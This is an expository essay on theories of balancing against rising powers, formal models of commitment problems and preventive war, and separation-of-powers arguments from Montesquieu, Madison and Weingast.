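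Waltz conceded that almost no distribution of power would clearly falsify his balance-of-power theory, because it predicts only a loose and changing condition of balance. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he defended the theory after the Soviet collapse had left the United States without an equal. He still expected a new balance to form but said that theory could not predict when. The strongest evidence against his theory would be a hegemony that lasted for generations among states that had the means to resist it.

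### Mearsheimer and the cost of resisting

Waltz thought that sensible states do not seek as much power as possible, because too much power leads other states to unite against them. John Mearsheimer disagreed in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argued that states cannot be certain of each other's intentions, especially twenty years ahead, so they cannot know how much power is enough. The safest position, in his view, is to be the only great power in one's region. He thought conquering the whole world was almost impossible because it is hard to move armies across oceans.

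In Mearsheimer's theory, every great power would dominate its neighbours if the burden were reasonable, and the others want to stop it. But resisting is also a burden, so each threatened state tries to leave the job to another. Mearsheimer calls this *buck-passing*, and he thinks great powers prefer it to balancing. They join the fight themselves when the rising power is too strong for the others to contain, and a distant power protected by the sea can wait longest.

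Christensen and Snyder argued that whether states pass the buck or bind themselves tightly to allies depends on what leaders believe about war. Leaders who think defence is easy expect a neighbour to hold out alone and leave it to do so, while those who think attack is easy fear that losing one ally would ruin them, and so follow it even into a war it started recklessly. Either way, other states may eventually restrain a great power, but possibly too late to save its first victims.

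### Walt and the balance of threat

In the Cold War, the alliance led by the United States was a good deal stronger than the Soviet one. If states simply joined the weaker side, Western Europe and Japan should have lined up with Moscow. Stephen Walt, a student of Waltz, used this to amend the theory in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that states balance against threats and not against power alone. The level of threat has four components:

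- aggregate power, meaning a state's total resources, such as population, industry and armed forces
- geographic proximity, because nearby states can do more harm than distant ones
- offensive capability, the part of its power that can threaten other countries' territory
- perceived intentions, or how aggressive others believe it to be

The Soviet Union was weaker overall than the United States, but it was next to Europe, had a large army suited to attack, and looked aggressive to its neighbours.

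Walt agreed with Waltz that balancing is much more common than bandwagoning. One reason he gave, in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), was that allying with the dominant power means trusting in its "continued benevolence". He expected states to bandwagon when they are too weak to affect the outcome, when they can find no credible allies, or when a war is nearly over and the winner is obvious.

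The dispute mattered a great deal to American policy. In 1947 Dean Acheson warned the cabinet that if Greece fell to the Soviet Union, Turkey, Italy, France and the rest of Western Europe might follow. If states usually join the strong, a great power has to defend even remote places. Walt thought they usually resist, so he called the burden of preserving American security relatively light.

The weak point in his theory is its reliance on perceived intentions. A historian who already knows that a state joined an alliance will easily find documents in which its leaders called the other side aggressive. A fair test has to judge perceived intentions from evidence that predates the choice they are meant to explain.

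If states respond to a great power's perceived intentions as well as its strength, a moderate power will meet less opposition than a bullying one of the same strength. This gives a strong state a reason to behave well that neither Hume nor Waltz offers. Walt still interprets events this way. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (2026), he wrote that nobody should be surprised at how the world was reacting to Donald Trump's threats.

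### Schweller and the attraction of spoils

Waltz and Walt both assumed that states choose sides mainly to be safe. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objected that many choose in the hope of gain. He argued that Walt had biased his findings by defining bandwagoning as giving in to a threat and then examining only threatened states. This excluded unthreatened states that joined the stronger side because it offered them something. Schweller compared these states to delegates at a party convention, who join the likely winner to gain future favours. Waltz had used a similar comparison to show how states differ from politicians.

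Schweller's examples come mostly from European diplomacy. In 1670 Louis XIV promised Charles II of England £225,000 a year and territory around the Scheldt estuary for helping him attack the Dutch. Bavaria, Baden and other middle-sized German states willingly joined Napoleon, who enlarged them at the expense of tiny ones. After beating the Russians at Friedland in 1807, he offered the tsar more land, and the tsar became his ally. Schweller argues that the coalition that finally defeated Napoleon would never have formed if he had not attacked his own allies and neutral states.

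To predict which states will join, Schweller compares how much each would sacrifice to gain more than it has (*x*) with how much it would sacrifice to defend what it has (*y*). He places states on a line by the difference, *x* − *y*. At one end are *lions*, satisfied great powers that would sacrifice a lot to keep what they have but little to extend it. *Lambs* are weak states that would sacrifice little for either. *Jackals* want somewhat more than they have and follow a stronger aggressor to share in its gains, as Mussolini followed Hitler. *Wolves* want so much more that they will risk everything for it.

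The scale loses information the theory depends on, because it gives the same score to states that nobody would expect to behave alike. A lamb with *x* = 1 and *y* = 2 scores −1, but so does a state with *x* = 8 and *y* = 9, which would fight hard both to keep its territory and to enlarge it. Analysts have to consider *x* and *y* separately, and both are hard to estimate before a crisis shows how much a government will sacrifice.

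According to Schweller, whether a rising power is restrained depends on whether satisfied states are together stronger than dissatisfied ones. Strong satisfied states, which he calls lions, will usually resist a rising power, but they are tempted to leave the job to others. Weak states, which he calls lambs, may give in, or keep their distance and hope to be attacked last.

Other writers also hold that fear drives bandwagoning but list different causes. E-International Relations' *Bandwagoning in International Relations* reviews a book by Motin, who explains bandwagoning by the potential hegemon's offensive capabilities, the support available from another great power, and any conflict a state already has with a third rival. Schweller's account of Romania, which sided with Germany for protection from Russia, Hungary and Bulgaria, fits the last of these causes.

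### Theories that expect order from preponderance

All the scholars discussed so far treat a very large concentration of power as the danger, but a second group thought that it could keep the peace.

A. F. K. Organski set out *power transition theory* in *World Politics* (1958) and developed it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). He pictured states as a pyramid with one dominant nation at the top. That nation shapes the rules of trade and diplomacy, and most strong states accept them because they profit from them. Power shifts mainly because countries industrialise at different times, and alliances can do little about it. Organski expected the danger of major war to be greatest when a dissatisfied challenger reaches rough parity with the leader. A challenger content with the existing rules could overtake the leader peacefully.

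In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin argues that a state tries to change the international system when it expects the benefits to exceed the costs, and that it expands until further expansion would no longer bring a net benefit. Once dominant, it provides some security and stable rules for trade, which other states largely accept because they benefit or respect its prestige. Over time, its position becomes more expensive to defend, rivals copy its technology, and its economy slows. Hume described a similar decline in overgrown monarchies, but he emphasized their reliance on mercenaries rather than the strain on their budgets. Unless the dominant state finds new resources or reduces its commitments in time, a major war usually decides who sets the next rules.

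Weak states have little protection against the dominant state in Organski's and Gilpin's theories. In both, the dominant state maintains an order that suits it, and other states obey because disobeying would hurt them or because they share the benefits.

G. John Ikenberry, a liberal rather than a realist, explained in *After Victory* (2001) why a dominant state might limit itself. A country that has just won a major war can dominate the others, go home, or try to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order. A lasting order requires other states to cooperate willingly, but they fear that the victor will exploit or abandon them. It can reassure them by joining institutions in which they have a say, such as alliances with permanent staffs and regular consultation. Democracies do this more convincingly because foreigners can see how they make decisions and can lobby them. The victor gives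 up some freedom now, and in return the rules may still favour it after its strength has declined.

Institutions are a proposed solution to the commitment problem of the strong, but they work only if the victor would face a heavy penalty for breaking its agreements. If the victor is too strong for anyone to attack, the penalty consists of what its partners could withhold, such as military bases, markets and intelligence. A victor that no longer needed these things could leave.

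### One rising power in eight theories

Suppose five states hold all the power in a region. Thirty years ago the *leader*, which lies overseas, had 45 percent of it, the *neighbour* 25, the *riser* 15, the *claimant* 10 and the *border state* 5. Since then the riser has grown to 35 percent, while the leader has fallen to 30 and the neighbour to 20. The other two states' shares have not changed. The claimant wants a province that belongs to the neighbour. The riser has a large army and wants new borders and new trade rules.

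The rising state is now the strongest but not a dominant actor, because the others together hold 65 percent. The predictions given for each writer are partly interpretation, especially for those who wrote about whole systems. Ikenberry's theory is about victors, so his entry is for a rising state that has already won a war for the leading position.

| Theory | Who balances | Who joins the riser | Who stays out | Is the riser restrained? |
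|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | Leader and neighbour, if their rulers are prudent | Rulers who mistake their interests | Rulers who see the danger too late | Usually, however moderately it behaves |
| Waltz | Enough states to restore a balance, by arming or allying | Free secondary states only if its side is the weaker one | Any state, for a time | Yes, at an unknown date |
| Mearsheimer | Neighbour first, leader only if the neighbour cannot cope | No great power by choice | Leader, for as long as it can | Late, and perhaps after the border state has gone |
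| Walt | States that feel threatened, above all the neighbour | Border state, if it has no ally or the war is decided | States that see little threat | Yes, if it looks aggressive |
| Schweller | Leader and neighbour, as lions | Claimant for the province, perhaps the border state from weakness | Lambs, and lions that pass the buck | Only if satisfied states outweigh the rest |
| Organski | Leader and other satisfied states | Dissatisfied states | States too weak to matter | No, major war is likely now that it has caught up |
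| Gilpin | Leader, unless it cuts its commitments | States that expect better terms from it | Not specified | When expansion stops paying, or by a great war |
| Ikenberry | Few, if it binds itself | Most, through shared institutions | States that do not believe its promises | By its own commitments, while leaving is costly |

Some of the apparent agreements in the table are accidental. If the leader and the neighbour combine, they have 50 percent against the riser's 35. Waltz and Schweller would then both expect the claimant to join the riser, Waltz because the riser is on the weaker side and Schweller because the riser can offer it the province. Their predictions differ if the neighbour hesitates and the leader faces the riser alone, with 30 percent against 35. Waltz would then expect the claimant to lean towards the leader, if it is free to choose, while Schweller would still expect it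 to join the riser.

Hume expected a rising power's moderation to make no difference to the opposition it met, while Walt expected moderation to reduce it. One can test this by comparing rising powers of similar strength that treated their neighbours differently. When the leader had 45 percent, the others could have outweighed it by combining. Waltz's reasoning suggests that they should have leaned toward doing so, while Organski would expect the satisfied states to support the leader's order. Organski expected the danger of war to be greatest when a dissatisfied challenger draws level, whereas many balance-of-power writers expect it to be greatest when one side is far ahead. Historians can check all of these predictions if they record a state's interests before it chooses sides and include states that had an opportunity to gain as well as states in danger.

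The theories' predictions become more similar if the rising power keeps growing. If it holds 60 percent of total power and four other states divide the rest, each of them may be too weak to change the result and unable to find an ally that could save it. Walt himself expected states to bandwagon under those conditions. Waltz and Walt give reasons to expect states to resist a rising power, but those reasons weaken as it approaches dominance. If the others wait too long, as Rome's neighbours did, even prudent rulers may decide that it is safer to submit.

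## Models of agreements between unequal parties

Theories of balancing predict whether other states will resist a rising power, but most barely address what that power could offer to prevent resistance. The simplest offer is a promise to behave well, and formal models can quantify the value of such a promise.

### Why a bargain should exist

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) examines why rational governments fight, given that war is expensive and they should be able to find a settlement both prefer. Suppose two states dispute a province that yields revenue of 1 every year. Both have a *discount factor* δ of 0.9, meaning that next year's revenue counts for 0.9 of this year's, the following year's for 0.81, and so on. The whole stream is therefore worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10. A war gives the winner the province permanently and costs each side 1.

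A state with a 70 percent chance of victory can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 from a war, and its rival can expect 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, for a total of 8. Without a war they would have 10 to divide, so any permanent division that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80 percent of the yearly revenue leaves both at least as well off as a war would.

If the stronger state's chance of winning rises to 80 percent, the range of acceptable shares of the revenue moves to between 0.7 and 0.9, but its width does not change. Fearon (1997) therefore argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* that a change in the balance of power need not make war more or less likely, although he added that the result does not generalise very far. Inequality instead affects the terms of the peace. Once the weaker state's chance of winning falls to 10 percent, fighting is worth nothing to it, and the stronger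 state can demand all the revenue without provoking a war.

### The shifting-power model

A settlement is harder to reach when the chances of victory are about to change. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes a demand every year, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. Suppose the declining state would win with probability 0.70 this year and with probability *p* from next year on. Next year the rising state will demand as much as it can get without a war. That leaves the declining state with exactly what it could then expect from fighting, 10*p* − 1. The rising state can be generous in the meantime, but it cannot give away more than this year's entire revenue, so the best peaceful offer is worth

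1 + 0.9(10*p* − 1).

For the declining state, fighting now is worth 6. Waiting is worth the same if its chance of winning next year, *p*, is about 0.656, so a fall from 70 percent to 65 percent is enough to make it prefer war. Fearon's general condition for war, δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)², gives the same threshold. Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and next year, *c* is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the discount factor.

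Both states would do better if they could permanently fix the shares at 0.7 and 0.3, which would be worth 7 to one and 3 to the other instead of 6 and 2. But nobody can hold the rising state to that division once it has grown stronger. Fearon stresses that the declining state fights because it fears the peace it would later have to accept. It does not expect an attack, and neither side has misjudged the other's strength or motives.

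Before 1914, Russia might have wanted to promise not to press so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary. Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, because a stronger Russia could have pushed further and Austria would have had to give way. He claims that this problem made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

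The rising state also loses because it can't bind itself, so it may have reason to limit its own growth. If it gave up enough of its new strength to keep the declining state's chance at 0.656, it could avoid the war and end up with 4 instead of 2. Fearon interprets the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their incentive to attack it.

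War is the only penalty in this model, so the model assumes the strict version of the claim and cannot be evidence for it. It does show how quickly a promise loses its value if that assumption is true.

### How large a shift leads to war

In Fearon's model, the rising state makes every demand, so it keeps everything that the two sides save by not fighting. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) derives a more general condition. The rising state cannot credibly promise to accept less than it could get by fighting, which next year will be 10(1 − *p*) − 1. It can credibly leave the other side at most the rest, 10*p* + 1, so its best credible offer today is 1 + 0.9(10*p* + 1). This is less than the 6 that the other side could get by fighting now only if *p* falls below about 0.456.

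| Declining state's chance next year | Value of peace if the rising state keeps the savings | Value of peace if the declining state keeps them | Value of war now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 0.40 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 6 |

If the chance falls to 0.60 or 0.50, peace depends on which side can insist on keeping what the two sides would save by avoiding war. At 0.40, no believable offer is good enough. Under Powell's condition, bargaining must fail when power shifts in one period by more than those combined savings.

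Fearon found that the same condition, a sudden shift of power, covers two other dangers. A state that does not attack when striking first is a great advantage gives that advantage to its opponent. A state that concedes a mountain pass may likewise be much weaker in the next negotiation. Fearon also modelled bargaining over territory that affects the chances of victory. If those chances change smoothly with each piece of land, the states avoid war through gradual concessions. Where small gains of land change the odds a great deal, the weaker state accepts one tolerable demand after another until it has almost nothing left. Where they matter less, the concessions stop at a stable division.

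The finding that a fall of five percentage points is enough for war depends on treating the cost of war as a fixed sum. If the states are more patient, with δ at 0.99, the province is worth 100 in total and a cost of 1 hardly matters, so a fall in the chance of victory from 70 percent to 69.6 percent would lead to war. Powell criticised Fearon's territorial model for this reason and preferred to assume that war destroys a fraction of the prize. If it destroys a fifth, very patient states are sure to fight only when the chance of victory shifts by more than 25 points. Large, rapid shifts are dangerous under either assumption, but small ones are dangerous only if the cost is fixed.

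### Repeated dealings with a dominant actor

After the shift, the weaker side can no longer threaten war, but the stronger side may still lose something by breaking its word. In the valley without police, suppose the landowner with forty hands gains 5 a year while she respects the old turns at the sluice, because her neighbours willingly sell her food and repair the channel. She could break the agreement and seize their stores for a one-time extra gain of 6, but from then on they would work only under guard, and her yearly gain would fall to 4.

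She would lose 1 a year, starting next year. Added up with discounting, a yearly loss of 1 is worth δ/(1 − δ), or 9 when δ is 0.9. Since 9 is more than 6, she keeps the agreement. In general, she complies if

*g* ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (*v* − *f*),

where *g* is the one-off gain from breach, *v* the yearly value of cooperation and *f* the yearly value of ruling by force. With these numbers she needs a δ of at least 6/7, or about 0.86. If rule by force were worth 4.5, the later loss would come to only 4.5 and she would break the agreement. If it were worth 5 or more, she would have nothing to lose afterwards, and no amount of patience would make her comply.

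The landowner in this example keeps her word because she depends on willing partners. Her neighbours never fight back and could not win if they did. The example therefore contradicts the strict version of the claim, but it is compatible with the cost version, because the neighbours impose a cost when they stop cooperating. Whether dependence is enough in a real case depends on how close *f* is to *v*.

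In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could reassure its rivals if advanced AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. States usually hold one another to account through repeated dealings, they write, but this works only if other states can impose consequences later, and a state with such an advantage might become too powerful for that. It would still be worse off ruling as a tyrant than prospering among willing partners. Patell and Guest think this loss is real but probably too small to make a promise credible by itself, so they also examine costly signals of restraint.

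The penalty also depends on how long the neighbours keep it up. The landowner still gains by breaking her word if they forgive her after ten years, when her total loss is 5.9, but not if they forgive her after eleven, when it is 6.2. Each neighbour would be tempted to make a separate peace with her rather than refuse good wages for that long. They may also disagree about whether she has broken the agreement, a difficulty at the centre of Barry Weingast's model of how citizens restrain rulers.

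The landowner's dependence on her neighbours can also end. Suppose that each year there is some chance that a machine will arrive that can do the work as well as willing neighbours. If she can seize the stores only this year, a chance above about 5 percent will lead her to do it now, since the losses that follow may soon stop. If she can seize them just as easily later, she will keep her word while the yearly chance is below a third, and break it when the machine arrives. If the neighbours foresee this, they are in the position of Fearon's declining state and have a reason to act while she still needs them.

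### Coalitions of three or more

When there are several independent states, the weak can combine against the strongest, but the strong can also combine to carve up the weakest. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, modelled this by assuming that leaders put their countries' survival first and otherwise want as many resources as possible. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989) then distinguished *system stability*, in which no state faces losing its sovereignty, from *resource stability*, in which the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies grow faster than others.

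Suppose three states have resources of 120, 100 and 80, and that any side with more than half of the total of 300 can defeat the rest and take what they have. No state has more than 150 alone, but any two together do. The two larger states could therefore destroy the smallest, but they would then have to divide its resources, and whichever ended up with more than 150 could destroy the other. Since each puts survival first, the only division both would accept is 150 each, which gives the largest state a gain of 30.

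The smallest state can offer the largest that same 30 immediately. The largest gains as much as it would have from the war, without fighting, and the distribution becomes 150, 100 and 50. This distribution is stable. The two smaller states together have exactly 150, which is not enough to defeat the largest. The largest could join one of them against the other, but it would gain nothing, because its partner would again insist on 150.

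A threatened state may therefore do best by raising a rival to exactly half of the total. All three states survive, although the smallest has given up more than a third of what it had. It survives because the other two cannot trust each other. In *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, Wagner (1986) reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which conflict of interest promotes stability. He found that systems of two to five actors can be stable even when one actor's gain is always another's loss, and that three actors are the most stable number in one well-defined sense.

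With resources of 160, 80 and 60, no such arrangement is possible. The largest state has more than the other two combined, so it needs no partner and can take by force anything they might offer. It is a dominant actor if it is willing to accept the losses. Because the three states' resources total 300, a state can conquer the other two only if it has more than 150.

A balance among strong states may also leave a small state unprotected. If four states have resources of 100, 90, 80 and 30, any two of the larger three hold a majority without the smallest. Even if the largest took all of the smallest state's resources, it would have only 130, less than half the total of 300. The larger three can divide those resources equally and end up with 110, 100 and 90, none above half, so in these models no state has a selfish reason to save the smallest.

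Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, asked whether a balance of power can work when nothing outside the system enforces agreements. They found at least one abstract world in which it protects every state's sovereignty, which they compared to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. This disproves the view that anarchy must destroy weak states.

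However, an arrangement that depends on one state holding exactly half the total is fragile. If the state with 150 grows by 2 percent in a year while the others do not grow, it will hold more than half and can conquer both. The smallest state's gift would then have protected it for only a year. Niou and colleagues include unequal growth, preventive war, geography and the costs of war in their theory.

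### Assumptions that change the results

In Fearon's shifting-power model, a war settles the dispute permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless one side is wiped out. Suppose instead that victory gives the winner the province for only five years, after which both states have the strength they would have had without a war. Preventive war would then be much less attractive. With the earlier numbers, the declining state would fight only if its chance of winning were going to fall below about 0.38, rather than 0.656.

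The repeated-dealings model assumes that the victims of a breach survive and can respond. Fearon illustrates a case where they do not with two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition does not help them, however much they value the future, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other is killed and cannot retaliate. An agreement with a dominant actor is in the same danger if the actor can destroy its partners in a single attack and has no use for them afterwards.

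The models described so far also treat arms as free. Suppose a state receives 0.5 a year but must spend 0.15 of it on deterring its rival. Peace is then worth (0.5 − 0.15) × 10 = 3.5 to the state, while a war that it has an even chance of winning, and that would end the need to arm, is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Powell points out that a state may prefer eliminating a threat to paying forever to deter it, and that Eisenhower appears to have considered doing so against the Soviet Union in 1953. A balance can therefore be too expensive to last even when neither side is gaining on the other.

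Everyone in these models also knows how strong everyone else is. But in 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Russia refused repeated offers of compromise. Fearon explains that Japan could not correct the mistake because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims, and revealing how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

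Doubt about the future can be as dangerous as a known decline. Suppose the declining state thinks its chance of victory will probably stay at 0.70 but may fall to 0.40. If the rising state keeps everything saved by avoiding war, a 15 percent risk of the fall is enough to make the declining state prefer war. Patell and Guest emphasize that doubt can also make war easier to prevent. If rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the leading state would use it against them, a modest reassurance may be enough.

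Finally, the models treat each state as one person. Powell relaxed this assumption by dividing a state into a governing faction and an opposition faction. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of the prize and the state would win with probability 0.7. A unified state would accept any peaceful share above 0.56. But suppose the government has a 50 percent chance of staying in office if it makes peace and a 90 percent chance if it wins a war, and that whoever is out of office gets only a fifth of the state's income. The government will then refuse any share below about 0.83, and the other state will concede no more than 0.76, so they fight, although peace would be better for both countries as a whole.

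Promises also weaken when intentions change. Patell and Guest note that this can happen because new officials take over, or because the same officials begin to want more as dominance comes within reach. The neighbours in the valley have the same problem with the landowner's nephew, unless he needs their goodwill as much as the landowner did.

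## Separated powers and constitutions that enforce themselves

Powell's divided state, in which a government and an opposition want different things, suggests that countervailing force could also come from within a state. If its parts have different interests, some may be able to restrain the others, and the people would not need foreign powers to make their ruler keep his promises. Hobbes rejected this idea because he thought divided powers destroy each other. A century later, the French writer and magistrate Montesquieu argued that England was free because it had divided its powers.

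### Montesquieu's England

Montesquieu sorted governments into republics, monarchies and despotisms in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). A monarch governs by fixed laws, while a despot follows his own will. Liberty Fund's *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers* explains that nothing in a despotism can check the prince. Montesquieu did not think republics were free by nature either. He wrote in Book XI, chapter 4, that everyone who has power tends to abuse it and to go as far as he can, and that even virtue needs limits. He concluded that to prevent abuse, "power should be a check to power".

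The sixth chapter describes how the English constitution does this. Montesquieu distinguished the power to make laws, the power to carry out public decisions such as war and defence, and the power to judge crimes and disputes. If the same person or assembly made the laws and carried them out, people would have reason to fear that the laws would be tyrannical and enforced tyrannically. If a judge also made the laws, he would have arbitrary power over people's lives and liberty.

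Separate offices restrain one another only if each can stop the others. In Montesquieu's England, the king can reject bills and decides when Parliament meets. Each house of Parliament can reject the other's proposals. Parliament can punish the king's ministers, though not the king, and it grants him money and soldiers for only a year at a time. If it granted them permanently, Montesquieu wrote, the king would no longer depend on Parliament. He conceded that such a system might be expected to stand still, but thought events would force its parts to move, and therefore to move together.

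He also worried about the army. He put it under the executive because an army's business is action, and he predicted that soldiers would respect their officers but despise an assembly. As safeguards, he wanted soldiers to come from the people, live among civilians and have no fortresses of their own, and he wanted the legislature to be able to disband them whenever it liked.

Montesquieu's England was partly an ideal. He said it was not his business to examine whether the English actually enjoyed this liberty, only that their laws established it. When he visited, from 1729 to 1731, Robert Walpole was running the king's government from a seat in the House of Commons and securing votes with offices and pensions. Montesquieu warned that liberty would end if members of the legislature ever held the executive power. British cabinets were later made up of members of the legislature, and Britain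 did not become a despotism. So a country can restrain its rulers without the strict separation he recommended, though it may then rely more on elections and an organised opposition.

### Madison and the ambitions of office-holders

James Madison drew on Montesquieu in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the proposed U.S. Constitution. In *Federalist 48*, Madison argues that most American states had greatly overrated the effect of "parchment barriers", the limits on each branch written into their constitutions. He worried most about the legislature, which he accused of drawing all power into its "impetuous vortex". In Virginia, Thomas Jefferson had complained that the assembly decided matters that belonged to the courts. In Pennsylvania, an elected council that reviewed the government's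 conduct had found that the assembly repeatedly broke the state constitution.

His remedy, in *Federalist 51*, published on 6 February 1788, was to give the members of each branch "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. The president can veto a bill, for example, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. A president who enjoys power has a selfish reason to veto bills that encroach on his office, so he protects the constitution even if he is not public-spirited. Madison summed this up as "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He added that the president and the judges would be independent in name only if the legislature could control their pay. The Constitution therefore bars Congress from cutting a judge's salary or changing a president's during his term.

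Madison also wanted each branch's means of defence to match the danger of attack. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he favoured splitting it into two houses with different methods of election and strengthening the weaker executive. Constitutional drafters can plan such a balance of power in advance, which independent states can rarely do. Some researchers have recently copied this design for groups of AI agents.

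A federal system provides what Madison calls a double security. The people first divide power between the states and the national government, and each government then divides its share among branches. The two levels control each other, and each also controls itself through its branches.

Separating powers does not protect a minority from a majority that controls every branch. Madison addressed that danger in *Federalist 10*, published in November 1787. He defined a faction as a group, whether majority or minority, that shares a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others. Voters can defeat a minority faction, but a majority faction can oppress people legally. He thought nobody could remove the causes of faction without destroying liberty, so he proposed to control its effects by making the republic large. A large republic has more interests and sects, so a majority is less likely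 to want the same injustice, and its members will find it harder to recognize their strength and act together.

However, if a large and varied country makes it hard for oppressors to combine, it may do the same to their victims. Madison knew that rulers could use division too. In an October 1787 letter to Jefferson, he called *divide et impera* (divide and rule) the "reprobated axiom of tyranny", but said that, with certain qualifications, it was the only policy by which a republic could be justly governed.

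### The branch that commands the army

The devices in *Federalist 51* do not explain why a president who commands soldiers should accept a court's ruling or leave office when his term ends. Hamilton wrote in *Federalist 78* that the executive holds the sword, the legislature commands the purse, and the courts have neither and need the executive's help even to carry out their judgments. Congress could refuse to pay a defiant president's troops, but armed men can collect taxes for themselves. A veto or an impeachment is also a parchment barrier unless other people treat it as binding.

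Madison came closest to an answer in *Federalist 46*, where he calculated that the country could support a regular army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, and that the states could oppose it with a militia of nearly half a million. The militia would be a literal countervailing force, but only if its members were willing to act together. In *Federalist 49*, he observed that people's reason is "timid and cautious, when left alone" and gains confidence as more people share an opinion. In *Federalist 51*, he called dependence on the people the primary control on government and the arrangement of offices a set of auxiliary precautions.

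### A sovereign and two groups

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the American political scientist Barry Weingast modelled this problem as one of coordination among citizens. He assumed that citizens have views about what a government may not do, and that a sovereign needs the support of enough of them to stay in power. The sovereign moves first, and can either respect the rights of two groups, A and B, or violate the rights of one or both. The groups then decide, without knowing each other's choice, whether to resist or acquiesce. Resistance succeeds only if both groups resist.

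Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, based the following payoffs on Weingast's game. Each cell lists the payoffs to the sovereign, group A and group B, in that order.

| The sovereign abuses | Both acquiesce | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| A | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
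| B | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

Abuse takes 6 from a group, but the sovereign gains only 3 because the seizure destroys the other half. If he abuses only one group, he passes 1 of the 3 to the other group. A group loses 1 by resisting, whether or not the resistance succeeds.

If the sovereign abuses both groups, each does better by resisting when the other resists (a payoff of 7 instead of 2) and by keeping quiet when the other keeps quiet (2 instead of 1). Submission and joint resistance are therefore both equilibria of this part of the game, meaning that neither group gains by changing its own choice alone. Let *r* be the chance that the other group resists, *L* the loss that successful resistance would prevent, and *k* the cost of resisting. A group should resist when *r* × *L* > *k*, which here means when *r* is greater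 than one in six. If the sovereign had to abuse both groups or neither, he would behave well when he expected them to unite, because he would get 6 by behaving well and 0 by abusing them.

Abusing one group is safer for the sovereign than abusing both. If he abuses A, B gets 9 by keeping quiet and only 7 by helping A to resist. B therefore keeps quiet whatever A does, so A has no reason to resist, and the sovereign collects 8. A round without abuse would give the three players 22 in total, compared with 19 when he abuses one group and 16 when he abuses both. But a self-interested sovereign who plays only once will not choose it.

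Weingast therefore relied on repetition. Suppose the same players meet every year, with a discount factor of 0.9. If both groups always resist when the sovereign abuses either one, he has no reason to try. B would give up 2 in the year it helped A. But if it refused, A would stop helping B, and the sovereign could abuse B from then on. B would then lose 6 a year, a discounted total of 54, so it helps A. The book chapter *The logic of commitment* gives a similar reason for people to uphold laws that do not suit them. If they abandon the law when it is inconvenient, they can no longer count on others to enforce it when they need it.

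B will help only if it thinks it may need help itself. If B expects to remain the sovereign's favourite, it gets 9 a year from his abuse of A and only 8 from a just government, so it will never help. If B thinks the sovereign picks his victim afresh each year, it helps only when its own chance of being chosen is above about 17 percent. A sovereign can therefore abuse a group indefinitely if nobody else expects the same treatment.

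Cason and Mui point out that the sovereign also remembers the past. He can favour B while it keeps quiet and make it his victim once it helps A. Helping then puts B in danger, so a self-interested B will not do it. A group that dislikes injustice might still take the risk. With these payoffs, B's dislike would be strong enough if it were willing to give up 1 to reduce the sovereign's payoff by 4. But B must also expect A to resist, and to help B in return later. Experiments in which volunteers play the game for money have since had mixed results.

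### What a written constitution adds

In Weingast's game, a group may be certain that the sovereign has violated its rights and still do nothing. Suppose resistance costs 4 instead of 1. Each group will then resist only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will too. If it thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that the other group sees the act as an abuse, it won't resist. The other group may make the same calculation, so neither resists even though both are angry.

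A constitution can help by settling in advance which acts call for resistance. If everybody knows that the sovereign may not tax without consent, and knows that everybody else knows it, an unauthorised tax becomes a signal for all of them to resist at once. Game theorists call such a shared expectation a *focal point*. Two friends who lose each other in a strange city may both go to the main railway station simply because each expects the other to think of it.

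Weingast applied the game to England's Glorious Revolution. On his account, the Crown could attack the Whigs while it had Tory support. James II then turned on the Tories too, and in 1688 leading men of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed the royal acts that both parties now agreed to treat as illegal, including keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The case fits the game well, but William brought roughly 15,000 soldiers, so it is weak evidence that the two parties could have succeeded by themselves.

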